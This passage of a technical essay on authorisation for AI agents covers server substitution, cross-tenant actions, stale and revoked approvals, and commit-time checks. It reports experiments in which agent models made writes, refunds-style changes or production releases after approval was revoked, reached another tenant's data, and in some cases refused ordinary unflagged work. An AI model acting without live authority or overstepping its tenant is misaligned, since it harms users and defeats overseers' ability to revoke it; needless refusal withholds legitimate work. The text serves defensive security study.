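An audience check protects a service from tokens meant for others, but it does not protect the user if a dishonest server replaces the approved one, because the replacement can accept any token. If the client requests a new token for the replacement's address, the token will even have the right audience.

*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026), an individual draft submitted to the IETF with no standing as a standard, describes a practical failure of tool-using agents in which another MCP server replaces the approved one and advertises a tool with the same name. Das proposes that a protected component issue authority for a single call, covering the tool, a digest of the arguments, the destination and the sink. Just before the call, the sink checks these against the actual call and its own identity. It uses up the authority in the same atomic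 step as the call. Authority issued for one payment service must therefore fail at another.

In Das's sample procedure, the tool's identifier is the name that the model wrote, so a replacement tool with the same name passes that part of the check. The procedure therefore has to rely on the server's address, which the software looks up when the agent proposes the call and includes in the digest of the proposed action. Checking the address would reveal a tool that had moved to another address, but not a new program at the old one. Cursor's repaired version covers a related case on the user's own machine by prompting for a new approval when the command that starts a tool changes.

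Das applies the same principle to browsers. If an agent moves to another site, any authority issued for the previous site becomes invalid. A confirmation to pay $40 at one shop should not carry over to a checkout page that the agent reaches through a link.

Tong and colleagues' system, AID-Guard, handles planned server changes with a counter called the boundary epoch. The maintainer advances it whenever credentials, endpoints or network routes change. AID-Guard checks the current epoch before it releases a request, so an approval that was queued when the company switched payment servers no longer works. A change after AID-Guard submits a request does not cancel that request. The authority holder also signs the audience, the action and the exact request together, which prevents an attacker from combining the audience of one proof with the request of another.

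The counter is only as reliable as the maintainer's list of routes. AID-Guard's prototype checks whether the system conforms to that list, but does not find routes the maintainer left out. If somebody copies the live address into the test worker's settings without telling anyone, the epoch stays the same.

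## Actions that land in the wrong tenant

A refund can reach the live payment service at the right address and still come out of the wrong client's account. The company's tenants share one payment service, so the address does not determine whose money it pays out. Each tenant also numbers its own orders, and both T-17 and T-71 have an order 8123.

Suppose the developers left the tenant out of the approved request. The supervisor reads a complaint from T-17's customer and approves a $40 refund on order 8123. The worker that picks up the request has just finished a job for T-71 and still has that session open. The payment service takes the tenant from the session, finds T-71's order 8123 and refunds the card on that order.

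| | What the supervisor approved | What the payment service executed |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Refund | Refund |
| Order | 8123 | 8123 |
| Amount | $40 | $40 |
| Service | `pay.example` | `pay.example` |
| Tenant | T-17, whose complaint she was reading | T-71, from the worker's session |
| Effect | The buyer of the lamp gets $40 from T-17 | A stranger gets $40 from T-71 |

The digest matches, and the proof names the right audience and has not been used before. A log that records only the operation, order, amount and service shows a successful refund. The mistake may go unnoticed until T-17's customer asks where the money is or T-71 checks its accounts.

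In this failure, someone approves an action for one tenant, but the component that executes it takes the tenant from somewhere else. This can be described as "tenant rebinding", though that is not an established term. A broader published term is "context diversion". *A Verifier-Side Acceptance Profile for Channel-Bound Agent Identity and Authorization* (Okutomi, 2026) defines it as accepting genuine credentials or proofs for a different service, tenant, task or target than the verifier intended. The term also covers proofs presented to the wrong endpoint. The document is an individual Internet-Draft, not a standard.

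A reused session is only one way an action can reach the wrong tenant. A gateway may add a header that names a tenant, a program may fall back on a default workspace, or a worker may cache one tenant's credential and use it for the next job. Database connections carry a similar risk. Opening a connection takes time, so many services keep a pool of open ones and reuse them across requests. If a connection stores the current tenant as a setting, the next request can inherit it. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Stochastic Deputy*, a study of a hotel-management system, that this can expose another tenant's data even though every query is correct and the audit trail looks normal.

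### Two failures of tenant separation

Two disclosures from 2025 show tenant separation failing in widely used products, although neither describes an approved action.

Microsoft's Entra ID holds the user accounts and permissions of organisations, called tenants, that use Microsoft's cloud services. In July 2025, the security researcher Dirk-jan Mollema found that a token from his own test tenant could give him access to any other tenant, except probably those in separate national clouds. His account, *One Token to rule them all*, explains that Microsoft's services used signed "actor tokens" to act for users when calling one another. Each actor token named the tenant for which Microsoft had issued it, but travelled inside an unsigned wrapper that named a user and, separately, a tenant. Azure AD Graph, an older interface to Entra ID, accepted requests in which the two tenants differed, and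 acted on the tenant named in the wrapper.

This case involved no agent or approval. Mollema only read data, in test tenants he had access to, but the flaw would also have let an attacker make changes as an administrator. *CVE-2025-55241*, Microsoft's public record of the flaw, classifies it as improper authentication. Microsoft released a fix worldwide three days after Mollema's report and found no sign of abuse in its own data. Customers could not have protected themselves, because no setting blocked these tokens and reading the directory left no logs in the affected tenant.

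The Entra flaw shows that signing the tenant's name gives no protection if the service then acts on a different, unsigned name. The same mistake would misdirect an approved refund. But an attacker had to exploit the Entra flaw deliberately, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary workers mix up tenants.

The other case did involve agents. Asana, which sells project-management software, launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could use their Asana data from other AI applications. On 4 June, it found a bug that could have exposed "certain information from your Asana domain to other Asana MCP users", according to its disclosure, quoted in UpGuard (2025). Nobody had attacked the server from outside. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data, and reports Asana's estimate that about 1,000 customers were affected.

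These accounts describe possible reads and mention no approvals or changes to data. *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (SANS NewsBites, 2025) reports that Asana took the server offline from 5 to 17 June and reset every connection to it. Asana may have reset the connections because they had kept the wrong tenant, or only as an ordinary precaution. Jessica Lyons of The Register noted that Asana's incident report gave no details of the coding error, so the case cannot be counted as tenant rebinding.

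OpenClaw's approvals that worked on another machine come closer, but nothing crossed from one customer to another.

### Putting the tenant into the approved action

The simplest precaution is to include the tenant in the request, as the six-field refund does. The supervisor then sees it on her screen, and the digest covers it. But if the payment service checks the digest and then takes the tenant from the session, it still pays from T-71's account. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) draws the same distinction for a more elaborate kind of proof, which can establish that a request satisfied the policy but cannot control what the agent does with the authorisation afterwards.

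The payment service therefore has to compare three tenants just before it pays. Let t_a be the tenant in the approval, t_s the tenant whose account the service is about to use, and t_r the tenant that owns the order it has found. It should pay only if

t_a = t_s = t_r

Okutomi adds that the verifier must take the expected tenant from its own trusted policy and treat a tenant named in a message only as an "observed value" to compare with it. Azure AD Graph instead let the message determine the tenant.

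Including the tenant in order numbers makes the comparison harder to forget. If the request refers to `T-17/8123`, a service that looks for that order among T-71's records finds nothing and stops. A long random identifier also prevents two orders from sharing a name, but it does not show which tenant owns the order. A service that searches all tenants' orders could find T-17's order by its random identifier and take the money from T-71, so it has to look up the owner as well.

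The other records between approval and execution also need to identify the tenant. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of an agent payment protocol, describes a hypothetical platform that stores approvals and payment credentials for many merchants together. The platform files them by token and transaction reference but not by merchant, so one merchant could obtain another's credential. The paper proposes labeling each entry with its tenant and releasing it only if the caller's authenticated tenant matches. It also proposes naming the responsible tenant in the audit trail, because an entry that names only the platform would not reveal the mix-up.

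Omitting the tenant ID can also block a legitimate payment. Suppose the worker builds its idempotency key from the order number alone, and T-17 and T-71 each have an order 8123. After T-17's refund, T-71's refund looks like a retry, so the provider returns the old result without paying T-71's customer. Fatmi avoids this kind of interference by giving each tenant separate policies, identities and state, and by not letting any decision for one tenant depend on another's.

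### When the model names the tenant

Many tools take the tenant as an input and check that the caller may use it. If the caller is an agent, a language model fills in that input and can choose the wrong tenant even when nobody is trying to mislead it.

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with vLLM, a program that runs language models for many users. To save work, vLLM stores the results of processing text and reuses them when another request begins with the same text. The researchers interrupted the loading of stored results for a tenant called ALPHA. The index still listed all the results as available, so a request from a second tenant, BETA, used parts that had never been loaded. In all ten runs, BETA's model produced a well-formed tool call that named ALPHA.

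The researchers recorded the calls without executing them, and a call would cause harm only if the service accepted the tenant named by the model without checking it against the authenticated caller. The researchers also set up the fault themselves, so the ten-out-of-ten result doesn't show how often the error would happen in ordinary use. But BETA's session was properly authenticated and the call passed its format check, so neither check would have caught the error.

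Comparing the model's choice with the caller's permissions helps only if the caller has access to a single tenant. Baig and colleagues tested agents working for a user who could access three hotels but was working on one. In 41 trials, the user's message gave a plausible reason to fetch another hotel's figures. The agents tried to in 26, and the server allowed it every time. The user had access to both hotels, so the result is less alarming as a data leak. It matters more for an approval that covers one tenant, because the same permission check would pass for the other two.

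An instruction to stay with one hotel worked in all 33 trials that included it. Of these, 18 used Claude, which had always fetched the other hotel's figures without the instruction. The other 15 used GPT-5.6 models, which had refused even without it. The researchers did not try the instruction on this request with the older GPT model or Gemini, both of which had fetched the figures every time without it.

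Their preferred design removes the tenant from the tool's arguments. The server reads it from a signed credential instead, so the model has no field in which to name another hotel. In 56 trials, no call to such a tool reached another hotel's data. In 12 of those trials, the agent still obtained such data outside the tool, because the test setup stored the permitted hotel where the agent could change it. The production system reads the permitted hotel from the signed credential, which the agent cannot alter without invalidating the signature.

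Reading the tenant from a credential also requires care. During development, Baig and colleagues found that their software accepted digits from other scripts, such as Arabic-Indic numerals, and treated them as equivalent to the digits 0 to 9. Group names that looked different to an administrator could therefore give access to the same tenant. The repaired software accepts only the digits 0 to 9 and rejects leading zeros.

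A verified identity is not enough to determine the right tenant for the refund, because the worker's credential covers every tenant. Only the approval can show which tenant the supervisor meant.

### Rules inside the database

Developers can also have the database enforce the separation. With row-level security, the database adds a condition to every query so that it returns only the current tenant's rows. If a developer forgets to filter by tenant, the query no longer exposes other tenants' data.

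Row rules confine a query to the current tenant but do not check that it is the right tenant. If a reused connection is still set to T-71, the payment service can read only T-71's orders, and a search for "8123" finds the wrong order. A search for `T-17/8123` on the same connection finds nothing, so row rules work best when combined with tenant-qualified identifiers.

A rule must also block access when no tenant is set. *A Consolidated Deployment Edition of a Microservice Core-Banking Platform* (2026) reports a failure of this kind in software that banks use to manage accounts. When the developers first ran the combined version, no component set the tenant. The shared filter applied only when a tenant was set, so requests ran without tenant restrictions and still returned success. In later tests, a user from one tenant tried to post a transaction to another tenant's account. The software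 reported that the account did not exist, and it saved nothing.

Queries that combine tables need to filter each table by tenant. In the hotel system, one hotel's booking can point to a guest record that another hotel created. For the most affected link between two tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another tenant's record. A query that filtered the bookings but not the guest records would have disclosed names and contact details from other hotels.

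Baig and colleagues compare two places to enforce the rule. In the stronger design, the application's database account can read only filtered views of the data, and a query that bypasses them produces an error. In the weaker one, all queries are supposed to go through a single module that adds the filter, but code that bypasses the module can read every tenant's data. The production system uses the weaker design because the stronger one requires changes to the main database. The researchers tried the stronger one only on a local copy.

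To avoid inherited settings, they open a new connection for every request. Opening one took 638 milliseconds, compared with 30 for a typical query, though it ran through a virtual private network and would be faster with the two machines side by side. They could instead reuse connections and reset the tenant each time. They haven't built this because a faulty reset would silently expose one tenant's data to another, but they now think it may be worth the risk.

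### Memory shared between groups

An agent's long-term memory can also mix information from different tenants before anyone approves an action. Suppose the refund agent learns in a conversation with T-71 that refunds go to store credit, and later proposes store credit for a T-17 refund. The request correctly names T-17 but uses T-71's refund method.

Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, proposes checking each memory before the model reads it. Liu uses "audience" for the people who may see a fact, not for the service that should accept a proof. When the agent records a fact, the software labels it with everyone present. If V is the set of people in the current conversation, the agent may use the fact only if

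V ⊆ A

for at least one permitted audience A. A fact from a group chat with Alice and Bob can therefore come up when the agent talks to Bob alone, but a fact that Alice shared privately cannot. A summary that draws on several facts is available only to people who could see all of them. If the software cannot tell who is present, it permits only public facts.

Liu tested two versions of the system on 10,000 computer-generated conversation histories. None of the 200,000 sets of text prepared for the model contained a forbidden fact, whereas searches of the same memory without the check included forbidden facts in 82% of cases. The design excludes forbidden facts as long as every search goes through the check, so the effect on useful memories is more informative. The check raised the share of relevant facts that appeared among the top five results from 67% to 97%, because facts about other people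 no longer took up places.

Giving the model forbidden facts rarely made it confuse one person with another. This happened in 7 of 9,984 answers without the check and in none with it, a difference too small to confirm that the check helps. The test used one model and artificial conversations, so the rate could differ for an agent that fills in payment details.

Liu's system controls only what the agent reads and does not authorise its actions. It also relies on other software to match email addresses and account names to the right people. If that software mistakes an employee of T-71 for one of T-17, the system lets the agent use T-17's private facts in the conversation.

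## Authorisation that has gone stale

At 10:12 the supervisor learns that the shop has already sent the customer a new lamp, and she withdraws her approval of the refund. At 10:20 the payment service still pays the $40. The tenant, order and amount are correct, and the proof of approval has not been used before. The withdrawal is recorded only in the approval service, which the payment service never checked.

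An authorisation can go stale in five ways, and each leaves its trace in a different place.

| Cause | Example with the refund | Where the payment service could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The proof lapses at 10:15 | In the proof, given a reliable clock |
| Revocation | The supervisor withdraws her approval at 10:12 | At the approval service |
| Tightened policy | From 10:05, refunds above $25 need two approvals | In the current policy |
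| Changed facts | A colleague sends a replacement lamp at 10:08 | In the order record |
| Changed agent | The operator replaces the agent's model at 10:10 | In a record of the agent's configuration, if anyone keeps one |

Expiry is the only one of these that the payment service can check without querying another component or looking up a record, which helps explain why so many systems rely on it. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp), a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, recommends expiry times because they limit how long anyone can use a stale permission. But it adds that authority should end when the reason for it ends, which for the lamp refund was at 10:08.

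A tightened policy is harder to interpret than a revocation. The supervisor's approval at 10:00 followed the rules then in force, and the new rule may or may not apply to refunds that are already waiting. If the company lowered the limit because of a wave of fraud, it presumably wants to stop those refunds. If it lowered the limit because its budgeting changed, it may be willing to let them through. Whoever writes the policy has to decide this, because the payment service has no way to determine it at 10:20.

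### How long a withdrawn approval keeps working

Many services accept a signed token after checking its signature and expiry, without checking with the issuer whether it has been revoked. Suppose the approval service issues a one-hour token at 10:00 and the supervisor withdraws her approval a second later. The worker presents the token just before 11:00, and the payment service accepts it and queues the payment for ten minutes. If nothing checks the approval again, the customer receives the money at about 11:10, 70 minutes after the revocation.

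Let r be the token's remaining life when the supervisor revokes it, and q the longest time between the service's last check and the payment. The longest possible delay between revocation and payment is

E = r + q

If the service also receives news of revocations, at most d after they happen, the delay becomes

E = min(r, d) + q

The table applies these formulas to a few arrangements, all with a ten-minute queue and a revocation immediately after issue.

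| Token life | What the service checks | When it checks | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Expiry, with two minutes' leeway for clocks | Before the queue | 72 minutes |
| 1 hour | Expiry | Before the queue | 70 minutes |
| 1 hour | Expiry | At payment | 60 minutes |
| 5 minutes | Expiry | Before the queue | 15 minutes |
| 1 hour | Expiry and a revocation list, updated every minute | Before the queue | 11 minutes |
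| 1 hour | Expiry and a revocation list, updated every minute | At payment | 1 minute |

Shorter tokens help a lot, but as long as the service checks only before the queue, the delay can't be shorter than the time spent in the queue. If the service instead checked a five-minute token at payment, the token would expire during the wait, and the service would refuse every refund that spent the full ten minutes in the queue.

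Automatic renewal can remove the limit. If the worker renews its token every hour and the issuer doesn't look up the approval each time, r starts again at one hour with every renewal. Bucci and colleagues distinguish the lifetime of a credential from the lifetime of the task it serves, and note that renewing a token at 3 a.m. does not re-authorise a task set up at 9 a.m. They call it "ghost execution" when the token is valid and the policy check passes but the task is over.

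When one service records approvals and another makes payments, even good designs leave some delay. In one design that Santos-Grueiro tested, the approval service issues a short-lived, single-use permission just before the payment. If the permission lasts τ and each clock is within ε of the correct time, the payment can happen up to τ + 2ε after the permission is issued, and a revocation during that period comes too late. In one of his examples, the permission is issued at tick 10 of a simulated clock and expires at tick 12. The owner revokes the original approval at tick 11, but the permission still works at tick 12. With a lifetime of a few seconds, this delay is much shorter than 70 minutes.

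Bucci and colleagues accept that a revocation and a request will always race each other. They put less weight on how fast a revocation spreads than on whether the service must check the current state before it acts. They claim, without giving figures, that most systems continue when they cannot complete this check. For a refund, refusing is the better default because the customer can wait until the approval service is available again. They accept continuing in emergencies and other cases where refusing would do more harm, provided that the designers chose this behaviour and justified it.

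### Two older treatments

Ordinary access control checks a user's rights once, when the user requests access. The usage control model (UCON), which Park and Sandhu published in 2004, keeps checking them during use. Suppose a contractor has a connection open to the customer records when her contract ends. A system that checked her rights only at login would leave the connection open, but one that follows UCON would close it.

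Re-evaluating rights during use works well for access that lasts, including an agent's session, where the operator's software can check the agent's rights before every tool call. A payment, however, can't be reconsidered partway through. Once the $40 has left the account, finding that the agent's right to spend it has ended doesn't bring the money back, so the last useful check is the one at commit.

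Re-evaluating also helps only if the permission data are recent enough. *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes how Google handles this for services including Drive, Calendar and YouTube. The system stores more than two trillion permission records and keeps copies in over 30 locations so that a nearby copy can answer most requests within milliseconds, but those copies can be several seconds behind the latest changes.

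Google's engineers wanted to prevent what they call the "new enemy" problem. Alice removes Bob from a document and then asks Charlie to add new text. If a server uses permission data from before the removal, Bob can read text that Alice never meant him to see. Zanzibar prevents this in three steps:

1. When Charlie saves the text, the document service asks Zanzibar whether he may edit. Zanzibar always answers this kind of request from the latest data.
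2. With a positive answer, Zanzibar returns a small token called a zookie, which encodes a time T_c later than every permission change that came before the edit. The document service stores the zookie with the new text.
3. When Bob tries to read the document, the document service sends the zookie along with its question. Zanzibar may answer from any copy of the data that is current up to a time T, as long as T ≥ T_c.

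Alice removed Bob before T_c, so every copy that satisfies the condition includes the removal. Zanzibar can still use a nearby copy most of the time, because most zookies are old. Only about one in a hundred checks needs data less than ten seconds old.

The guarantee prevents old permissions from applying to new content, but the lamp refund needs a stronger one. If the order record carried a zookie from 10:00, Zanzibar could check permission at 10:20 using data from 10:11 and still meet the guarantee, but the check would miss the withdrawal at 10:12. Zanzibar would normally use fresher data, but a payment service should not depend on that. The service should request a check against the latest data, as the document service does when Charlie saves.

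Even then, a short interval would remain between the permission check and the action. Pang and colleagues do not require the document service to check permission and save the document in one transaction. That is reasonable for documents, because Zanzibar checks every later reader again. But nobody checks a refund again after the money has gone, so withdrawing permission between the check and the payment has no effect.

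### A queued action that outlived its policy

OpenClaw's gateway can queue an action for one of the computers it controls and deliver it later. According to GitLab's *OpenClaw may have stale policy enforcement for queued node actions* (2026), one of the 17 advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, the gateway did not check queued actions against the current policy when delivering them. If the policy was tightened while an action was queued, the change did not apply to that action.

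| | Queued action in OpenClaw |
|---|---|
| What the policy permitted | A command that was on the list of permitted commands when it entered the queue |
| What the product executed | The same command, after the operator had tightened the list |
| What the fix checks | At delivery, the command is still on the current list and among the commands currently declared |

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-30547* lists version 2026.3.22 as the first fixed version. OSV's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026), which reproduces the public record of the flaw, classifies it as a time-of-check error. VulnCheck's *openclaw policy bypass via unvalidated queued node actions* warns that an attacker could use the outdated list to run commands that the operator no longer allows. The flaw can also harm an operator without an attacker, because someone who removes a dangerous command from the list would expect that to stop every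 copy that has not yet run.

The fix shortens the exposure but doesn't eliminate it. Santos-Grueiro points out that the gateway checks the policy when it delivers the action, and the other computer executes the action afterwards. In the formula above, q falls from the whole time in the queue to the time between delivery and execution.

He classes this as the only one of the 17 cases in which the permission itself was out of date. One case is little evidence of how often stale permissions cause harm in agent products, and security researchers may be less likely to notice revocations than rewritten files. The problem predates agents. In 2024, the developers of Jenkins, a program that builds and tests software automatically, reported that users could rebuild an earlier run even after the approval of its script was revoked. Santos-Grueiro ran Jenkins' own test for this defect and confirmed that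 the affected version allowed the rebuild and the repaired version refused it.

### How agents respond to a change

An agent could in principle notice that its authorisation no longer holds and stop on its own. Santos-Grueiro tested this with two openly available models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma 4 31B, and three commercial models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each worked on 18 service tasks in which the agent reads records, prepares a change and writes it. The instructions permitted the change only while the approval and the conditions under which it was given still held.

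In the test runs, something changed as soon as the agent finished its first preparation or write. For example, the owner withdrew the approval or a record moved to a new version. Each task had two such changes, and the agent faced each one under three conditions: with no signal, with a factual notice alongside the result of its preparation, or with no notice but a tool for looking up the current status at any time. The table shows in how many of 36 runs the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change. For Fable, it counts only the runs that the provider answered.

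| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which the agent used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 | 15 | 26 | 0 |
| Gemma | 34 | 10 | 32 | 6 |
| GPT | 25 | 1 | 2 | 34 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 | 0 | 22 | 12 |

The column without a signal makes the models look worse than they were, because in 22 of the 36 runs the change affected the approval or the agent's permission to continue, and none of the agent's ordinary tools could have revealed it. An agent could have seen the other 14 changes by reading the record again before writing. In those 14 runs, GPT still completed 8 tasks without authority, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 runs that its provider answered. Every model's instructions stated the rule.

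Notices worked much better than the status tool for every model except GPT, which used the tool in nearly every run. This makes sense because a notice appears in the text the model reads next, while a status tool helps only a model that calls it. But a notice can arrive too late. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures under this condition, the model had sent the preparation and the write together, so the change was already made when the notice came.

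Santos-Grueiro paired runs that included a notice with runs that did not, matching only runs in which the model had behaved identically up to the change. With the notice, unauthorised completions fell from 29 to none in Sonnet's 34 pairs and from 32 to 8 in Gemma's 32. The reduction was statistically significant for all five models. Every model except Qwen also completed nearly all the tasks in which nothing changed, so their improvement does not come from stopping work altogether.

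He repeated the changes with a service that refused unauthorised writes. In 42 of each model's 108 runs, the agent could still finish properly, for instance by reading the new version of a record and preparing the change again. GPT did so in 30, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. In the other 66 runs, the owner had withdrawn the authority without replacing it, and the right response was to stop.

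These figures compare the effects of different signals and do not estimate how often agents act on stale approvals. Santos-Grueiro wrote the tasks and policies himself, each task ran once under each condition, and the change always came at an awkward moment. Fable's results are also selective, because its provider refused 107 of its 288 runs under a cyber security misuse rule that also catches harmless work. The provider refused every run of three tasks and none of six others, so the answered runs are not a fair sample of the 18 tasks.

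A narrower experiment tested whether a model would hold back when the software explicitly flagged a necessary fact as no longer valid. It used 54 synthetic tasks with several kinds of change. Qwen went ahead in 207 of 215 flagged cases, GPT in 4, and Gemma and Sonnet in none. Fable went ahead in 8 of the 128 that its provider answered. But the cautious models also held back when nothing was wrong. GPT refused all 54 unflagged tasks on the grounds that it needed to check again, which the experiment did not allow. Sonnet carried out 22 of them and Gemma 25. Some of the apparent response to the flag was therefore a general reluctance to act. The response for going ahead was also named "safe_commit", which may have affected the choice.

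### Successful tasks without authority

Stale authorisation is easy to miss in testing because the task succeeds. Santos-Grueiro took three tasks (changing an address, returning an order and cancelling one) from τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers of a simulated shop. He kept the original tools and scoring program, then added a permission that the account holder could revoke. In one condition, the account holder revoked it immediately before the agent's first change to the database.

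The scoring program gave full marks to 13 of the 15 runs, although in each the agent had made a change after the customer revoked permission. Gemma, GPT, Fable and Sonnet each made such a change in all three runs, and Qwen, which rarely finished a task, made one once. The scoring program worked as designed, because it compares the final database with the expected one and the original benchmark has no revocable permission. But a developer who chose an agent by its score would not learn of this failure. In every run where the agent asked for the status and learned of the revocation, it withheld the change, although Qwen never asked.

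Coding agents showed the same pattern. On OpenHands, the models fixed two historical bugs in Requests, a Python library, then tested and published their work. The release owner had approved publication to production, the version that users receive. In some runs, the owner silently revoked this approval after the agent had read it. Publication to staging, a rehearsal copy, had separate approval, and the agent had instructions to publish there if it lost permission for production.

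When the release service checked only that the code had not changed unexpectedly, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production without authority in all 12 runs. Their code passed its tests, so the usual checks on software quality would not have caught the problem. When the service also checked the approval, it blocked all 12 attempts to publish to production. The agents published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in one. None had used the command for checking the status before the first attempt.

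Qwen and Gemma published anything in only 2 of 32 runs, mostly because they reached the step limit, so their results are weak evidence of how they would treat a revoked approval. Santos-Grueiro again devised the release policy, and the 12 unauthorised publications are a direct result of using a service that does not check approvals. The agents' move to staging is more informative because it depended on what they did after the refusal.

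### Changes after the model's last turn

Notices and status tools help only if the model gets another turn before the write executes. With LangChain's approval component, it may not get one, so it could miss a change to the ticket while the write waits for the reviewer.

Santos-Grueiro tested each of the five models on five ticket tasks. In 23 of these 25 runs, the approver or the ticket's owner changed something. Those 23 runs contained 28 writes that waited for approval, and LangChain on its own carried out all of them without valid authority, as expected, since it rechecks nothing when the tool runs. In matching runs with an added check, the software refused every such write. The result shows that a better model would not have helped, because the model had already finished its part.

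In all 20 protected runs with models other than Qwen, the agent responded to a refusal by reading the ticket again before trying anything else. Those runs then produced 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

An approval can go stale even when no one else changes the record. When the models put two writes to one ticket into a single message, the first write invalidated the approval of the second, which was then refused. GPT and Gemma read the ticket and obtained a fresh approval, and Fable obtained one by sending the write again. Sonnet read the ticket but ended the task without making the second write, and Qwen grouped its calls again and never completed it.

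### When the agent has changed

Changing the agent has little effect on an approval of one exact refund, because the payment service pays the recorded amount to the recorded card whichever model proposed it. The change matters more for a standing permission. Suppose the operator watches the refund agent for a month and then lets it issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. A week later, the agent has a new model, a new tool and a rule in its memory that it derived from customers' emails. The permission still applies to "the refund agent", but the operator never evaluated this version of it.

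Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that such a permission fix three things from the start:

- a ceiling B, the largest set of effects the permission can ever cover
- an initial set of permitted effects within B
- a "transition envelope", which lists the kinds of change in the agent or its task that the permission survives

A monitor that the agent cannot alter checks the envelope before each protected action. If the agent has changed in a way that isn't on the list, the monitor suspends the permission, however small the requested refund. Otherwise it limits whatever authority the agent currently claims, P_prop, to the part that lies within the ceiling:

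P = P_prop ∩ B

The agent can give up authority at any time. It can gain authority within the ceiling only by meeting the conditions in the permission, and only the user can raise the ceiling.

The proof that a changing agent stays under the ceiling is short. Let Req be the effects that the monitor attributes to a request and Eff the effects the request actually has. Then

Eff ⊆ Req ⊆ P ⊆ B

The monitor enforces the second and third steps by comparing sets. The first step is an assumption, and it fails if somebody changes what a tool does without changing its description. For example, a refund tool could start sending the customer's details to another company, which its name wouldn't reveal.

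Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change to watch for. The agent's model, instructions or memory may change, and so may its tools or the agents it delegates work to. The task may enter a new phase, text from outside may become a lasting instruction, or somebody may weaken the controls around the agent. A new phase is easy to overlook because the agent itself can stay the same. A coding agent that moves from testing to publishing has the same model and tools, but its next action has far greater consequences.

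Simpler rules would end the permission too often or fail to end it when they should. If the operator tied it to a digest of the agent's entire state, every new memory would end it, while a permission tied only to the list of tools would remain valid after the model was replaced. Asking for confirmation each time would avoid both problems but make the standing permission pointless.

Operators often give an agent more freedom after good results. If the agent produces its own test results or success reports, it can influence how much freedom it gets. Zhang and Zhang allow such evidence to adjust authority below the fixed ceiling but don't count it as protection. An operator who starts the agent at $10 and raises its limit to $50 based on its own record should assume a risk of $50 per refund from the first day.

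The paper reports no measurements, so it is unknown how often a real agent would cross its envelope or how often the monitor would suspend it for a harmless update. Writing the envelope also takes judgement, and an operator who finds the suspensions annoying can simply add more kinds of change to the list.

### When nobody can withdraw the approval

Revocation works only if the person who gave the authority can still take it back. If someone who has asked an agent to pay household bills falls seriously ill, the agent will keep paying under the last instruction it received. The payment service will still treat those payments as authorised because it has received no revocation.

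Bucci and colleagues propose that systems track whether the person can still authorise, redirect or revoke what the agent does. They call this "subject agency state" and distinguish five levels.

| State of the person | What the system should do |
|---|---|
| Normal | Follow current instructions and accept new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable, such as asleep or travelling | Continue within the limits the person set in advance |
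| Impaired | Do only what the person authorised in advance for this state, and hold new instructions |
| Unresponsive | Transfer authority to a representative the person has named |
| Permanently incapacitated, after a formal assessment | Follow the person's earlier wishes under a legal arrangement such as a durable power of attorney |

The proposal builds on existing law on incapacity and identifies a real omission. According to the draft, widely used authorisation standards such as OAuth do not define how a service should learn about the person's condition when the agent acts. But impairment is much harder to establish than the expiry of a token. The draft proposes inferring impairment from presence, responsiveness and departures from usual behaviour. It mentions a working demonstration but gives no error rates, and it leaves open who should have the authority to decide.

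Mistakes in either direction would be harmful. If the system misses an illness, the agent carries on as before. If it wrongly classes a capable person as impaired, the agent stops accepting her instructions, and the draft makes no exception for an instruction to stop. Suppose she then sees a wrong payment in the queue and tries to withdraw it. The system would hold her withdrawal, and the payment could go through if she had authorised that kind of payment in advance. Zhang and Zhang's rule that authority may always shrink would avoid this, because the system could hold instructions that give the agent more power and immediately obey those that reduce it.

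For the refund company, the more common case is a supervisor who resigns. The standing permissions she granted remain in the approval service, but she is no longer there to explain why she granted them. The company can limit the problem by giving every standing permission an expiry date and naming a second person who may revoke it. It can also review the permissions she granted on the day it closes her account.

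## Checking authority again at the moment of effect

Reviewing a departed supervisor's permissions updates the approval service, but a refund already in the queue stops only if the payment service checks those permissions just before it pays. Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule for this last check, which he calls commit-time authorisation. The sink, here the payment service, may produce an effect only if one complete five-part justification for that effect holds at the commit.

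| Part | What must hold at the commit | For the refund at 10:20 |
|---|---|---|
| Live grant | An approval or other authorisation for this exact effect is still in force | The supervisor has not withdrawn her approval |
| Current premises | The outside facts behind the decision have not changed | Order 8123 is still at the version she approved |
| Finished dependencies | Every step that had to come first is complete | The fraud check has passed |
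| Exact binding | The request about to run is the authorised one | $40 to the original card, for tenant T-17 |
| Permitted path | This worker or branch of work may still act | The operator has not cancelled the job |

A policy can leave out premises, dependencies or the path for actions that have none, but it always requires a grant and a binding.

In symbols, let c be the exact effect that the sink is about to produce, and let J = (g, P, O, b, e) be a justification made up of a grant, premises, dependencies, a binding and a path. Then

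Valid(J, c) = Shape(J) ∧ Trusted(J) ∧ Coherent(J) ∧ Live(g, c) ∧ Current(P) ∧ Ready(O) ∧ Bound(b, c) ∧ Eligible(e)

where ∧ means "and". The last five conditions are the rows of the table, evaluated against the state of the services at the commit. Shape requires J to contain each part that the policy asks for exactly once. Trusted requires each part to come from a service that the policy trusts for it, so the order database cannot vouch for an approval. Coherent requires all the parts to belong to the same justification.

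An action can have several justifications, for instance if two supervisors approved the same refund. If S is the set of them, the sink may commit when

∃ J ∈ S such that Valid(J, c)

So if one supervisor withdraws, the other's approval is still enough, provided that it is complete and current.

### Two invalid approvals that look valid together

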